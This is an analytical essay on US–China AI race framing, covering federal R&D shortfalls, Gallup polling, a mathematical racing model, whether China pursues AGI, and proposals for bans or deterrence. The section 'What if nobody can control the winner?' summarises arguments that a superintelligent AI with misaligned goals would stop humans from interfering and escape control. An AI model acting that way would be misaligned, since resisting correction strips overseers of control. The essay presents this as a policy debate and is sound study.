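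The spending plan fell furthest short. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* reports that the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The commission wanted funding to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, which implies $4 billion in 2023 and $16 billion in 2025. Actual funding in 2025 was therefore below the level planned for 2023. The CHIPS and Science Act had authorised more money for research agencies, but Congress then appropriated much less, according to the Atlantic Council, another think tank.

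The United States has stayed ahead in AI models anyway, largely because companies paid for them. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The commission could still prove right about China, since the decade it gave runs until 2031, but so far the lead has not depended on the federal money it asked for. Schmidt and Work's other worry, that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs, has proved more accurate. The Atlantic Council describes a widening gap between private laboratories with advanced computing and universities that lack enough of it.

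## How AI safety advocates contest the race framing

*NatSec Tech* covers the dangers of AI, but mostly those that people create with it. In episode 78, Margaret Busse of Utah's commerce department described the state's Office of AI Policy, which tries to encourage innovation, protect the public and keep officials learning about the technology. After its work on mental health chatbots, the office planned to look at deepfakes and AI companions. In episode 91, on nuclear and biological threats, Dimitri Kusnezov described Future Safe, a Nuclear Threat Initiative project that uses emerging technologies such as AI to spot such threats early. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, he stressed that "fighting technology with technology is the only path forward", which leaves little room for choosing not to build a technology.

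In episode 97, SCSP adviser Rama Elluru and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation gave a first-hand account of the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. SCSP's summary refers to a shift away from "Western-centric safety concerns", which makes safety sound like a regional preoccupation, though SCSP may only have been reporting the mood at the summit.

SCSP's episode descriptions never mention loss of control (when people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down), though a guest may have raised it in conversation. The most likely place is episode 75, where Eric Schmidt talked for 45 minutes about biotechnology and the rapid progress of AI.

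Episode 87 comes closest to addressing the trade-off between safety and speed that worries AI safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Elluru and Justin Lall of Gallup discussed a poll their organisations had run together. It surveyed 3,128 American adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 per cent preferred speed even if it meant fewer such rules. Yet 79 per cent thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent wanted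 to keep the rules and also thought a US lead was important.

The 80 per cent figure is a weaker mandate for AI safety than it looks, because Gallup asked about safety and data security in one question. Plenty of people who have never thought about losing control of AI would like companies to protect their data. The finding that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release is more useful to safety advocates.

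The same poll comes close to an experiment on race framing, which presents AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent of respondents supported American development of autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries built such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent.

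SCSP and Gallup polled 3,152 adults in June 2026 and found that trust in AI was still low and optimism about its economic effects had fallen. But Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) highlights findings about knowledge and training rather than the choice between safety and speed.

The critics discussed below do not mention the podcast. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* comes closest, naming Schmidt, NSCAI and SCSP among the influences on Washington's thinking, but not *NatSec Tech* or Meserve. The critics object to race framing in general, so their objections apply to the show only as far as its guests adopt that framing. Many guests discuss other subjects, such as magnets or shipyards.

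### Does racing make AI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the basic worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

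A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), and rearranging this gives the highest safety level that the leader can afford:

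leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ *e*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent, with no change in anyone's technology. The leader can be more careful because the runner-up minds losing less.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1. At full enmity, the risk is two in three for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and five in six for five such teams. If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, the risk is one in two. More knowledge therefore increases the risk in this model, which is a problem for people who publish estimates of the AI lead, though governments would also need that kind of knowledge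 to check that a rival was keeping an agreement.

The model also gives some support to protecting the American lead. Doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 at full enmity improves safety exactly as much as halving the enmity, and someone who favours export controls on chips could reasonably cite this result.

But a policy can change both numbers. Suppose controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. Safety would then fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the model can't show whether real controls raise or lower safety.

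The closest competitor of a leading American lab is usually another American lab, so keeping Chinese companies further behind does not widen the leader's margin. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage making a similar point, that the actual race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can, is mostly between companies based in the US. These companies are presumably less hostile to each other than to Chinese ones, which helps, but they are very close together in the race.

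Critics also point to cases where opponents of regulation have used China as an argument. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

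*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) connects the arms-race framing to what it calls a "deregulation sacrifice" in domestic policy. It also contains evidence for the milder view that race framing makes rules harder to pass without ruling them out. Republicans and Democrats both talk about beating China, but Democrats tend to add that well-designed guardrails can help innovation. Most respondents to SCSP's own poll saw no contradiction between competing with China and regulating AI.

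People who favour racing mainly reply that a country in second place can't make AI safe for anyone. If the US slows down alone, a less careful developer may win the race, whereas a comfortable lead would give American labs time to be careful. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. In the model the leader does so automatically, because it gains nothing extra by finishing far ahead. Real companies make money by releasing products sooner, so a government would probably have to force them to wait.

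### Is China in the race?

Critics have objected to the rhetoric of an AI race almost since it began. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both talking about a race and having one. They were concerned about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the defence think tank CNAS, describes the "AI arms race" story as a mistaken view of the risks that creates new ones.

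Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

Chinese policy documents give him a good deal of support. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, a step that a state-run attempt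 at AGI would probably require.

Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, put the question to two other China and technology specialists at Brookings. Kyle Chan said no, because the idea "flattens everything". He described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but care more about getting it into factories, hospitals and government offices than about reaching some threshold first. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed that the race framing is too simple, but he did not think Americans had invented it. He said that people on both sides use the race for their own ends, and that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". His view is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely".

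There are other reasons to be cautious about concluding that China is not pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Chinese labs spend far less than American ones, but that could be due to a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment. Governments also choose what to put in their published strategies, which may leave out some of their aims. American officials are not foolish to plan for a Chinese push towards AGI, but they go too far when they describe it as an established fact.

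Much of this disagreement is about whether the race has a finish line. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the idea that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination. If that is possible, even the few months between American and Chinese models might matter enormously. If AI is more like electricity, as Chinese planners have suggested, the country that uses it best gains most, but nobody wins outright. Edelman leans towards the second view. He said nobody will get "some big memo" when AGI arrives, and that a form of it has arguably arrived already.

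Talk of a race may also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows that China may not be racing now but warns that it could feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. This is plausible because Chinese officials read American strategy documents, and some will argue that China must race if the United States has declared a race. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

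That is one remark, relayed by an American, and Beijing has had other reasons to speed up, including the chip controls themselves. Also, if American rhetoric does push China into racing, the race will at some point become real, and pointing out who started it will be of little use to an official who has to respond.

### What if nobody can control the winner?

Some safety advocates would object even if China were racing as fast as it could. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has called the contest a suicide race because whoever builds superintelligence first would lose control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose an AI system's goals precisely or check which goals it has learned, because modern systems are trained rather than designed piece by piece.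 A system much more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would have reason to stop them from interfering and the ability to succeed, whichever country's company trained it.

In the racing model's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any team can choose a high safety level with present methods. In their view, a longer lead gives a team more time but doesn't make its work safer unless it uses that time to stop. They want governments to enforce an international ban.

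The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is a milder version of this. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, also signed, and either could plausibly appear on a podcast like Meserve's.

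One reply is that the premise is far from certain. Many researchers think the risk is real but smaller, or that labs will learn to control stronger systems by working on weaker ones. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, and thinks a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be very bad, might still choose to race. But the risk can be left out of the comparison only if the sole question is which country builds superintelligence, and it has to be counted if another option is that neither does, at least for now.

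The harder problem is whether that option exists. If China ignored a ban, supporters of the race would consider the US worse off, and Yudkowsky would consider it no safer. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* does not mention enforcement. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is pessimistic for this reason, describing a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. On that account, convincing both governments of the danger would not be enough to stop them.

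Tegmark responds that countries can keep competing over AI tools that people can control, and need to give up only the systems that nobody can control. This would preserve most of the economic and military benefits that *NatSec Tech* guests discuss, if governments could agree on which systems are controllable.

### People in both camps

In March 2025 Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American crash programme to build superintelligence, arguing that China would notice and might retaliate or sabotage it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program".

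Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected the idea that the US should try to win the competition with a single sprint, and proposed deterrence instead. Under what they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. It could do this by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking data centres. They had not given up on competition, and also wanted to make more chips in the US and keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists.

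For deterrence to work, a government has to detect the rival project in time, judge correctly how close it is to AGI, and avoid starting a war by attacking it. The Lowy Institute argues that deterrence would fail because the first country to reach AGI would gain so much that both sides would rather launch an unfinished system than wait.

Wang's part in this is odd because two months earlier he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He may have seen no conflict, since one can want to win a long competition and still oppose one especially dangerous way of trying. The advertisement may also have been meant for customers in Washington, since Scale AI had defence contracts.

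Anthropic, a leading American AI company, combines the two positions more openly. Researchers worried about the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns of catastrophic risks and also wants tighter chip controls. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to keep up. This is the same argument for a protected lead that Tegmark criticized when he spoke of a suicide race. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they serve its commercial interest as well as its stated principles.

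The overlap extends to staff and money, as people with much the same fears have designed or funded both the Biden administration's strategy and the criticism of it. Jason Matheny worked at NSCAI after researching existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published *Racing to the Precipice*. Transformer names him among the people behind the 2022 chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that helped shape the strategy. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder.

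Unlike AI safety advocates, most of the China specialists who question the race metaphor start from evidence about Chinese policy rather than from fear of superintelligence. Some still reach a similar conclusion. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, answer the question of who is winning with "Artificial intelligence is winning", and add that neither country is ready for what AI will bring.

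The two governments have also been talking about AI. They held their first official talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, under Trump, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). (The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

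Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this. Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the US set the global standard. His change of tone suggests that race framing does not prevent negotiation, as some of its critics feared it would. But human control of military decisions is much easier to agree on than a limit on how capable either country's AI may become, which is what Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for.
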